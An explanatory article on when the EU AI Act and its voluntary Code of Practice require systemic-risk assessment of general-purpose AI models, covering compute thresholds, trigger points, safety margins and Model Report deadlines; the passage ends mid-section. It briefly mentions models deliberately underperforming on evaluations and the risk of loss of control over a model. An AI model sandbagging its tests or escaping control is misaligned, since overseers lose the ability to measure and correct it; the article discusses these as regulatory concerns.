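# When EU rules require systemic risk assessment of general-purpose AI models

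## What do the EU rules require of the most capable AI models, and from when?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it covers AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or border control. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots and coding agents. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own software. Every provider of such a model has some basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm, such as from a model helping someone make biological weapons.

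The Act contains no timetable for that assessment. Timing matters because a developer trains a model for months, adjusts it, releases it, and then gives it new tools or more computing power, so a test from one month can be a poor guide to the model in use the next. The timetable comes from a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office.

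### Which models the extra duties cover

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

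The class is therefore relative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not tie the phrase to a fixed level of capability, and the Commission expects the required level to change as models improve. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so in practice they are the best available reading of the law.

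Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model falls into the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of data, so a model with 100 billion parameters would pass this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

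The count is cumulative and includes the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes evaluations, experiments whose only result was what the staff learned, and the computation used to make a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore be capable but stay below 10^25 floating-point operations, in which case the Commission would have to rely on evidence of its capabilities. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent.

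### Notification and the four duties

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because developers allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

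A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission's position is that a dangerous model with good mitigations still presents systemic risk and that its provider must keep assessing it. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk anyway.

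Article 55(1) contains the substance, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* condenses into a short list. The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
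- keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to which the model led directly or indirectly, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Article 55 gives no date or interval for the risk assessment. The Act's closest guidance on timing is in recital 114, part of the explanatory preamble, which says that providers should assess and mitigate risks continuously, with appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle.

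### When a model's life begins, and when it reaches the market

"Lifecycle" therefore carries a good deal of weight. The European Commission places its beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large body of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs beforehand fall outside it. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. A fine-tuned version is in this sense the same model as its base, even if the provider sells it under another name. (If a different company makes the change, it becomes a provider in its own right only when the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation.)

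The Commission reads Article 55 as requiring continuous risk assessment over that whole span. It suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". The guidelines don't specify how long the intervals should be or which decisions are key.

On any reading of the rules, the key decision is whether to place a model on the market, which means first making it available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. This applies wherever the provider is based and however the model is supplied, including through a download, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app or an API (an interface through which other software calls the model). The Commission also counts some internal use as placing on the market, so how far the duties reach unreleased models is open to dispute.

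A provider places a model on the market only once, because only the first making available counts and later versions are the same model. An upgrade two months later is a change to a model already on the market, and whether it needs a new assessment depends on different rules.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

The European Commission announced the final version of the code of practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. The remaining chapter, Safety and Security (hereafter "the Code"), is only for providers of models with systemic risk and contains the timing rules.

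Signing the Code is voluntary. On its page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission confirms, together with the AI Board of member-state representatives, that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act. Supervision is simpler for signatories because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may also treat adherence as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Under the Code's own terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only European harmonised standards provide a formal presumption of conformity, and the Code is a stopgap until those exist.

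In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant to fewer companies than this number suggests, because a provider may sign without having a model with systemic risk, and the Commission describes the group to which the chapter is relevant as small. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only that chapter and has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

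Meta refused to sign the Commission's AI code, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties under Article 55 as one that does. It must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code's deadlines do not bind it directly, but they are the obvious benchmark, so a provider that reassessed its best model only once every two years would need to explain why.

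### The dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to add safeguards or recall a model from the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission applies this later date throughout a model's lifecycle, which it considers to include the provider's further development of the model. A company still fine-tuning a model that it first put on the market in early 2025 could therefore argue that even the newest version has until 2027 to comply. A model from a new pre-training run, first put on the market after August 2025, has no grace period.

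*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect is to delay the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. It did not change the rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55 or the three dates above.

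One amendment affects the Code by removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it in a formal act. The EU reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The change removes one way the Code's timetable might have come to apply to companies that did not sign it.

### The Code's two documents and its calendar

A signatory has to produce two kinds of document. The Framework describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across all its models. In it, the signatory defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels, based mainly on capability, that it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also states when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The Model Report covers a single model. In it, the signatory describes the model's risks and safeguards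 to the AI Office and explains why it judges the risks acceptable. The signatory has to keep this report up to date.

Systemic risk assessment, as the European Commission's Code page presents it in the Safety and Security chapter, has a thorough form and a lighter one. A full assessment has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
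2. It analyses each risk, using evaluations of the model, general information such as incident databases and forecasts, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from step 1.

The provider does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a later full assessment may require much less new work than the first.

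In between, the provider runs lighter-touch evaluations. These are quicker tests, often automated, that need not meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations. The provider runs them at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework, such as a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development or a widening of user access. Once the model is on the market, the provider must also gather information about it until its retirement, which is called post-market monitoring. If the evaluations or monitoring reveal something worrying, the provider must investigate further and may have to carry out a full assessment.

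The Code calls for assessment at these moments:

| Moment | What the signatory must do | Place in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| At trigger points, along the entire lifecycle | Lighter-touch evaluation | Measure 1.2 |
| Before placing the model on the market | Full assessment and a Model Report | Measure 1.2, Commitment 7 |
| When there is reason to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a material change in capabilities | Full assessment and an updated Model Report | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 |
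| At least every six months, for the provider's most capable models on the market (with exceptions) | Full assessment and an updated Model Report | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 |
| From placing on the market until retirement | Post-market monitoring | Measures 1.2 and 3.5 |
| After a serious incident | Take the incident into account in the risk assessment | Measure 1.2, Commitment 9 |
| When lighter-touch evaluations, monitoring or incidents give cause | Broader or deeper assessment, up to a full one | Measure 1.2 |
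| Every 12 months from placing on the market, or sooner if the Framework no longer seems adequate or the provider may not be following it | Review of the Framework and of the provider's adherence to it | Measure 1.3 |

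## What testing is required while a model is still being developed?

While developing a model, a signatory must run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points it chooses, and investigate further if the results warrant it. The Code does not specify how often to test or which results warrant further investigation. These rules are in the second paragraph of Measure 1.2, in the chapter on the European Commission's Code page.

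A provider has good reasons to test a model during development as well as just before release. A partly trained model may already be worth stealing. Measure 6.2 lets a provider phase in security as the model's capabilities grow, so the provider needs to know how capable the model has become. Measure 4.2 covers both development and release, so a signatory may continue developing a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The first full assessment with a set date is the one before release, so during training much of the evidence for that judgement has to come from light tests.

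### Choosing the trigger points

Measure 1.2 requires lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" along the entire model lifecycle. It gives six examples of what a provider might use to define these points: time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute (the computation a trained model uses to produce answers) and affordances (what the model has to act with, such as tools). A provider can use one of these, combine several, or choose something else, such as a benchmark score.

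Each kind of trigger follows one route by which a model can become more dangerous and misses others. The Code names only the kinds, so the examples here are hypothetical:

| Basis of the trigger | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A test every four weeks | A rapid improvement between two dates, for instance after the developer adds more chips to the run |
| Training compute | A test each time the total computation doubles | Gains that need little extra training, such as those from a short round of fine-tuning or from new tools |
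| Development stage | A test after pre-training and another after fine-tuning | Changes in the middle of a long stage |
| User access | A test before the model goes from the research team to all staff, and another before outside testers get it | Gains while the circle of users stays the same |
| Inference compute | A test before the developer lets the model use ten times as much computation per answer | Gains from further training, and users who get a similar effect by running the model many times and keeping the best answer |
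| Affordances | A test before the model can run code or browse the web | Growing skill with tools the model already has, and tools that another company connects to it |

The gaps in the training-compute row matter a good deal. Measure 7.6, which covers changes that call for a new Model Report, lists further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples of what can materially change a model's capabilities. None of these has to add much to total training compute. For example, if a developer finishes pre-training and then adds a round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that uses a fifth as much compute, the total rises only 1.2-fold. A provider that tests at each doubling may therefore not test the resulting model. A trigger at the end of each training stage would cover this case. Most sensible schedules would therefore use more than one kind of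 trigger, though the Code does not require it.

Providers are not entirely free to choose their trigger points, because Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe and justify them and their usage. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a provider whose only trigger point came just before release would struggle to show that it had covered the entire lifecycle. A weekly test would surely be enough, but the Code offers no way to tell whether a schedule between those extremes is frequent enough. One of its recitals makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk at each point in the lifecycle, which supports frequent tests for a model close to a dangerous level and fewer for one well behind its competitors.

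### How much training can happen between two tests

Training compute is the easiest of the six to illustrate with numbers. A provider might, for example, trigger a test each time compute doubles or quadruples, because a model's performance tends to improve by similar amounts each time compute grows by the same factor. But most of the training run can then fall between the last two tests.

Let the whole run take an amount of computation C, with a trigger at every k-fold rise and the last one exactly at the end. The previous trigger then came at C/k. The share of the computation spent since that trigger is

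(C − C/k) / C = 1 − 1/k.

The share is 75 per cent for k = 4 and 50 per cent for k = 2. In a 100-day run at a constant pace, a provider that tests at each fourfold rise would test on day 25 and not again until day 100. If it tested at each doubling, the last gap would run from day 50 to day 100.

These percentages show how long the developer goes without testing the model, at a time when it is more capable than ever before and a surprise would matter most. They do not measure how much more capable the model has become. The move from a quarter of the computation to all of it is one fourfold step, and it may improve the model no more than the previous fourfold step did. Testing can also be less complete than in the example, which assumes that a trigger coincides with the end of the run. If the run stops just short of a trigger, almost the same share of the computation comes after the last test,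 and no compute-based trigger covers the finished model.

A smaller multiple shortens the last gap but requires more tests. Reducing the gap to 10 per cent of the run requires a k of about 1.11. That means 44 tests, counting from the point where the run is 1 per cent complete, compared with seven for k = 2 and four for k = 4. A provider could get the same final gap with only ten tests by testing after each tenth of the planned computation. Equal steps are large multiples early on (the second test comes at twice the computation of the first) and small ones towards the end, so a larger share of the tests comes late in the run, when the model is strongest, than with a fixed multiple.

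### What a lighter-touch evaluation may leave out

Evaluations in a full assessment have to meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the Code. The main ones are:

- The results must be accurate within the test setting, be a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and be reproducible.
- The elicitation, meaning the technical work to bring out the most a model can do, must be state of the art. It must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
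- The tests must cover the provider's safeguards, including under attack, to the extent that its decision depends on them.
- The evaluators must be qualified and have adequate access, computing power and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions: when it is similarly safe to or safer than a model that already counts as safe, and when the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

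Lighter-touch evaluations are exempt from these requirements, and the 20 business days for a full evaluation largely explain why. A three-month training run contains about 65 business days, so three full evaluations in a row would nearly fill it, and the model would have changed by the time each one finished. A lighter test might be a fixed set of questions or programming tasks that software runs and scores on each new checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training.

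Because these tests are quick, a low score can come from a weak test as well as from a weak model. A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training may also follow instructions poorly and fail tasks that it could manage after a little fine-tuning. An automated test measures only what its designers thought to include. The Code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, but that requirement applies to the evaluations in a full assessment.

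The exemption covers the quality of the test, and probably doesn't allow a provider to test whichever version of the model is convenient. For risk assessment, "model" in the Code generally includes the most advanced versions and variants of them with few or no safeguards. If a provider ran its light tests only on a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, it would partly be measuring the refusals and would learn less about what the model could do without them.

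### From a light test to a full assessment

Under point (1)(d) of Measure 1.2, the provider must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one, based on the results of its light tests, its monitoring and any serious incidents. Suppose a model solves 15 per cent of an automated set of hacking tasks at one trigger point and 40 per cent at the next. The provider could deepen the assessment by rerunning the tasks with better prompts and tools to see how much the score rises, or broaden it by testing related abilities, such as working for long periods without human help. The most extensive option would be to go through all four steps of a full assessment in the middle of training.

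All three responses are consistent with the Code. Carrying on as before would arguably be consistent too, if the provider could explain why the higher score made no difference to the risk. The Code sets no numerical threshold, whether a score or a rate of increase, at which a full assessment becomes compulsory.

Other provisions narrow the provider's choice somewhat. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and its decision on whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the test. A provider can use these two requirements to set the light-test score that triggers a full assessment. For example, if a tier begins at 60 per cent on the hacking tasks and the margin is 15 percentage points, a light-test score of 45 per cent would trigger one. The duty to describe the "usage" of trigger points in the Framework plausibly covers such a rule,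 though the Code does not spell this out.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example Framework that defines trigger points for both full and lighter-touch evaluations. A company that adopts such trigger points gives up some discretion in advance, which is probably the best time to do it, because pausing a training run for weeks of testing is expensive and the staff who have to decide whether to pause will be under pressure to find the results reassuring.

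Even without a full assessment, the provider must take the results into account in its safeguards. It might, for example, let fewer employees access the model's parameters. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

### Forecasts of higher risk tiers

The provider runs light tests on its current model and also includes forecasts about future models in its Framework. For each risk with defined tiers, it estimates when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts produced with other providers. The provider has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose best model has reached the second of four cyberattack tiers might estimate a 30 per cent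 chance of exceeding that tier within six months and a 70 per cent chance within a year, assuming its next training run uses five times as much computation.

A forecast like this is a reason to test the next run more often, especially towards its end. The Code does not explicitly link forecasts to how often providers test. But under Measure 4.2, a provider that can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable must add safeguards and identify, analyse and judge the risks again before it proceeds. This applies to a company that expects its current training run to cross a tier for which it has no safeguards ready, so the company cannot wait for the next trigger point.

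The forecasts will often be wrong, and the Code specifies no penalty for that, but the provider must keep the Framework up to date. If a light test shows that a model has reached a tier a year earlier than forecast, the provider needs to revise the forecast. It may also need to review the whole Framework, because the model's capabilities have changed materially.

### When the Framework must be ready

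The trigger points are in the Framework, so the Framework's deadline affects how early in training they exist. A signatory must have confirmed the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. Confirmation means that the Framework has passed the company's own approval process. The two-week limit makes a difference only if release comes less than six weeks after notification.

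A company without a Framework might work out on the first day of its main training run that the run will exceed 10^25 operations. Under the Act, it has up to two weeks to notify the Commission, and under the Code it then has four more weeks to confirm its Framework, so training may have been running for six weeks by then. It has another five business days to give the AI Office access to the Framework, which brings the total to seven weeks, more than half of a three-month run. The deadlines fall earlier if the company makes its estimate before the run and notifies the Commission then, as the Commission expects.

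The duty to assess the model continuously already applies during those weeks, but the company may have no approved trigger points. This is mainly a problem for newcomers, because an established provider has a Framework it can extend to a new model.

### How the rules changed during drafting

Earlier versions of the Code were more specific about development. Under Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024), a signatory would update its Framework as necessary and make sure its evaluators were ready before starting a training run. It would also estimate the computation it intended to use and, if the estimate put the model in the systemic-risk class, notify the AI Office before training began. During training, it would gather evidence at "regular milestones", such as every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that adjusts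 the raw amount of computation for improvements in algorithms. The draft counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training too.

The same group's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) made the testing rules stricter. Before the final training run, the Framework had to be ready and the evaluators had to have designed and tried out their evaluations. Signatories had to set milestones in advance at points where the model could become significantly more capable. The example was now every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, with wider spacing early in training and closer spacing later. If results suggested that the model was approaching a high risk tier and might cross it before the next milestone, the signatory had to collect more evidence first. Forecasts had to include intermediate milestones, such as changes in measurable indicators that the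 signatory expected to see before a model reached a tier. The drafters said they wanted to specify milestones "beyond the generic 'continuous'".

The *Second Draft* was more lenient on notification. Signatories still had to estimate a model's computation before training it, but they then had two weeks to notify the AI Office, and they did not have to notify it if they had strong reason to believe that they would not put the model on the EU market. Some respondents had objected that the estimate was an extra obligation, but the drafters kept it because they thought companies were unlikely to start such costly runs without knowing roughly how much computation they would need. They made the exception to notification because developers train some models only for internal purposes or as experiments.

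The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. The European Commission described its structure as more streamlined in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The commitment on timing in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required assessment "at appropriate points along the entire model lifecycle", starting during development, and left the specifics to measures in a separate document. An example Framework that METR wrote at this stage has separate parts on planning development and on development itself, so those measures probably still distinguished the two phases.

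The drafters also removed the key performance indicators, which were numerical targets such as the percentage of risk tiers with a forecast. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's social effects, complained that the draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted" compared with the first version. Its examples were the narrower range of risks and weaker protection for whistleblowers, not the timing of tests.

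The final text of July 2025 dropped the compute example, the intermediate milestones in forecasts, and the duty to have the Framework and the evaluators ready before the final training run. The compute example is the smallest loss because it was only a suggestion in both 2024 drafts. The rule about a model approaching a high tier was more valuable because it covered the danger that a model crosses a tier between two tests. Point (1)(d) covers the same situation but lets the provider decide how to respond. Dropping notice before training has changed less than it might seem, because the Commission expects such notice anyway.

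The final list of possible triggers improves on the 2024 drafts, whose milestones dealt with training, including fine-tuning. It adds user access, inference compute and affordances, which can raise the risk from a model without further training. Another improvement is that the provider must now justify its choice of trigger points in the Framework.

The drafters have publicly explained the looser wording only in general terms. In a statement, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without applying either to the timing of tests. The statement accompanies the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The drafters' principle of avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics could explain the change, because training compute is a proxy for capability, but the *First Draft* contained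 both that principle and the fourfold example. In the statement, the chairs also recommend reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, and ask the AI Office to issue guidance in between. A review or new guidance could bring back a minimum frequency for tests during training.

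## What must be finished before a model goes on the EU market?

A signatory must carry out a full assessment and conclude that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before first making the model available in the EU. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report justifying this conclusion by release day, or up to three weeks later if the AI Office allows it. These rules are mainly in Measures 1.2, 4.1, 4.2 and 7.7 of the chapter, which is on the European Commission's Code page. Under them, the signatory decides whether to release the model and needs no prior approval, but the AI Office can challenge the decision afterwards.

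### From a list of risks to a decision

The company first identifies the risks. It looks for any beyond the four compulsory ones by considering five broad types of harm (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and asking which the model could cause on a large scale. It then writes scenarios for each risk. A cyberattack scenario might describe a criminal group with modest skills using the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write the code to exploit it.

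In the analysis, the company tests whether the model could do what such a scenario requires of it, and uses literature and expert interviews for the rest. The company can express its estimate of the harm as a probability distribution, a range in euros or a single word such as "moderate", so two companies with the same test results could submit estimates that are very hard to compare.

The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. A model that reaches a high tier can still go on the market if strong safeguards make the risk acceptable, and the Framework sets out which safeguards each tier calls for. The company must judge each risk separately and then the overall risk, but the Code gives no method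 for combining the separate risks.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may not proceed if any risk is unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be. It has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. There is no limit on the number of rounds. Even if the company has only added a filter, it has to start again from identification, because a safeguard can change the scenarios. For example, if a filter blocks open requests for hacking code, attackers may split the job into harmless-looking pieces, and the company has to consider that possibility before it can test for it.

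Later rounds usually take less work because the company can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. If the model itself has not changed, the results for the version without safeguards remain valid, and most of the new testing concerns the filter. The company can also use results from light tests during training, but only as supporting evidence because those tests have lower standards.

This reuse is limited to earlier assessments of the same model. For a new model that closely resembles an old one, Appendix 2 of the Code offers a different shortcut. A company may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold:

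- it foresees no materially different risk scenario;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The old model must normally have gone through a full assessment, although a model that was on the market before the Code was published can also qualify. A developer that uses the shortcut does not need external evaluators. The shortcut is useful for a smaller or cheaper model, but a new flagship will rarely qualify because its developer built it to score higher than the old one.

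### What rigorous testing adds in time and effort

A full evaluation probably differs most from a quick test in its elicitation. The company must draw out as much capability from the model as misusers could, and must also test the model in the way it expects customers to use it. This can mean building software that lets the model work through a long task, giving it tools, or fine-tuning it so that it stops refusing requests.

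Even the number of attempts matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with the Code, records tests that gave models flexible limits on the length of their work and others that scored them over five attempts. If a model solves a task in 20 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five with probability

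1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

An attacker who can check whether an exploit works needs only one success, so for that scenario the higher figure is the relevant one.

The Code's figure of at least 20 business days covers designing or adapting an evaluation, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. The figure is an example, not a fixed minimum, so a company that reruns a familiar test could justify less time. A study in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help may well need more. Four risks do not need 80 business days if the company has enough staff and computing power to evaluate them in parallel.

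External evaluators also need adequate time. Developers have given them anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A company that cannot find qualified evaluators may go ahead without them if it began searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of external evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

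The AI Office has not yet settled which external evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office published its response to their comments in October and described it as its current view, which may change.

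### How large the safety margin must be

The company tests a model over a few weeks, but people may use it for a year or more. Under Measure 4.1, the safety margin must therefore allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". It must also allow for errors in the assessment, including weak elicitation, and for safeguards that users disable or get round.

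The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" and gives no number or formula. It also doesn't specify how far ahead the margin must reach. One simple way to apply the rule would be to treat a model as still below a tier only if

s + e + g × m < T,

where s is the model's score, e the allowance for weak elicitation, g the expected rise in the score per month, m the number of months to cover, and T the score at which the tier begins.

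The same test score can put a model below the tier or in it, depending on the company's assumptions. Suppose the tier begins at 60 per cent on a set of hacking tasks, the model scores 42, and the company adds 6 points for elicitation. If it expects the score to rise by 1.5 points a month and looks six months ahead, the total is 57 and the model stays below the tier. Over nine months the total is 61.5, and the company must treat the model as having reached the tier. At 2.5 points a month, the total is 63 after six months, so the model reaches the tier then too.

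Six months is a natural choice for m. The Model Report must describe the techniques the provider plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, and a provider's most capable models generally need an updated report within that time. But the Code does not connect either period to the margin.

A company might argue for a shorter period because it will assess its own upgrades before releasing them. This is reasonable for changes it controls, but not for gains that come from outside, such as when another firm builds better tools around the model. The margin has to cover at least those gains.

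A company that picks convenient numbers faces some check, because it must detail its margins in the Model Report, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would fail. The AI Office can therefore compare companies and question the one with the thinnest margin. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider. A company whose last two models turned out 10 points stronger than its tests had indicated would struggle to defend a margin of 5 points.

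### When the first Model Report is due

Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office receives the full text, with only the redactions that national security law requires.

The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report explains why the company accepted the risks, under what conditions those reasons would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision. It also includes any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method. The company can send the detailed evaluation results, sample outputs and external evaluators' reports later, so the AI Office may lack most of the supporting evidence for up to three weeks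 after release.

Only the paperwork can be late. The company must still finish the assessment before release.

The Code does not specify how a company establishes good faith. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, until August 2026 the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented their commitments as acting in good faith. That was a general start-up policy, and the Commission now enforces the duties in full. A company that wants the extra 15 days would be wise to raise the matter with the AI Office before release.

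### A calendar for a hypothetical release

Suppose a company new to the Code wants to release its first model with systemic risk in autumn 2027, but it finds an unacceptable risk in its first round of assessment.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | The company estimates that its planned training run will exceed 10^25 operations and notifies the Commission | Article 52 of the Act |
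| 12 April to 6 August | It trains the model and runs lighter-touch evaluations | Its own trigger points |
| 3 May | Last day to confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification |
| 5 to 30 July | It holds a public call for external evaluators | The Code's example of 20 business days |
| 9 August to 3 September | Internal and external teams evaluate the trained model | The Code's example of 20 business days |
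| 6 September | It decides that the cyberattack risk is not acceptable | Measure 4.1 |
| 7 to 17 September | It adds safeguards | Its own engineering |
| 20 September to 1 October | It tests the safeguards, goes through the steps again and finds the risks acceptable | Measure 4.2 |
| 4 October | It places the model on the market and supplies the Model Report or an interim version | Measure 7.7 |
| 25 October | Last day for the full report if the AI Office accepts the delay | 15 business days after release |

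Eight weeks pass between the end of training and release. Without the second round, the company could have released the model four weeks earlier. If the new safeguards had needed another full 20 days of testing, the release would have been delayed until 18 October. With a competitor about to launch, the company has an incentive to avoid a delay by using assumptions that let the model pass the first time.

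### When the tested version is not the released one

The company in the calendar stops training before the evaluations begin. It could instead keep training while the evaluators work on the August checkpoint, and release a later checkpoint in October. The Code has no specific rule for this case, but several of its provisions are relevant.

Because the assessment generally has to cover a model's most advanced versions, testing only the August checkpoint is not enough if the October one is stronger. The company can argue that it need not repeat work that is still appropriate, but whether the earlier work is still appropriate depends on what has changed. Extra training that only makes the model refuse more requests leaves the results for the unprotected version largely valid, while another round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks could make the hacking test results obsolete.

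A strict reading also fits better with the rules for later updates. If a company deliberately changes a model already on the market in a way that requires a new report, it must assess the change before releasing it. It would be odd if the company could avoid that assessment by making the same change a week before launch.

The sensible compromise is to run the slow evaluations on a nearly finished checkpoint and repeat the automated ones on the version that will go out. But small test sets are poor at detecting a difference. Suppose that both checkpoints score about 40 per cent on separate samples of n tasks. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between the scores is roughly

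1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n).

With 100 tasks, this error is about 14 percentage points, so the company could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. With 1,000 tasks, it is about 4 points. Giving both checkpoints the same tasks usually reduces the error, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out. A company that relies on such a comparison should include the remaining error in its safety margin. If the later checkpoint is clearly stronger, the company needs to repeat the slow evaluations that the change affects.

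In its Model Report, the company must describe the versions it releases and show how evaluation scores compare across versions. This helps the AI Office see whether the strongest results came from the version customers received.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview on the EU market?

All these deadlines depend on the date a model is first supplied in the EU, which is hard to determine when a company gives the model only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, through its Project Glasswing programme. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the recipients were mainly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, and government agencies.

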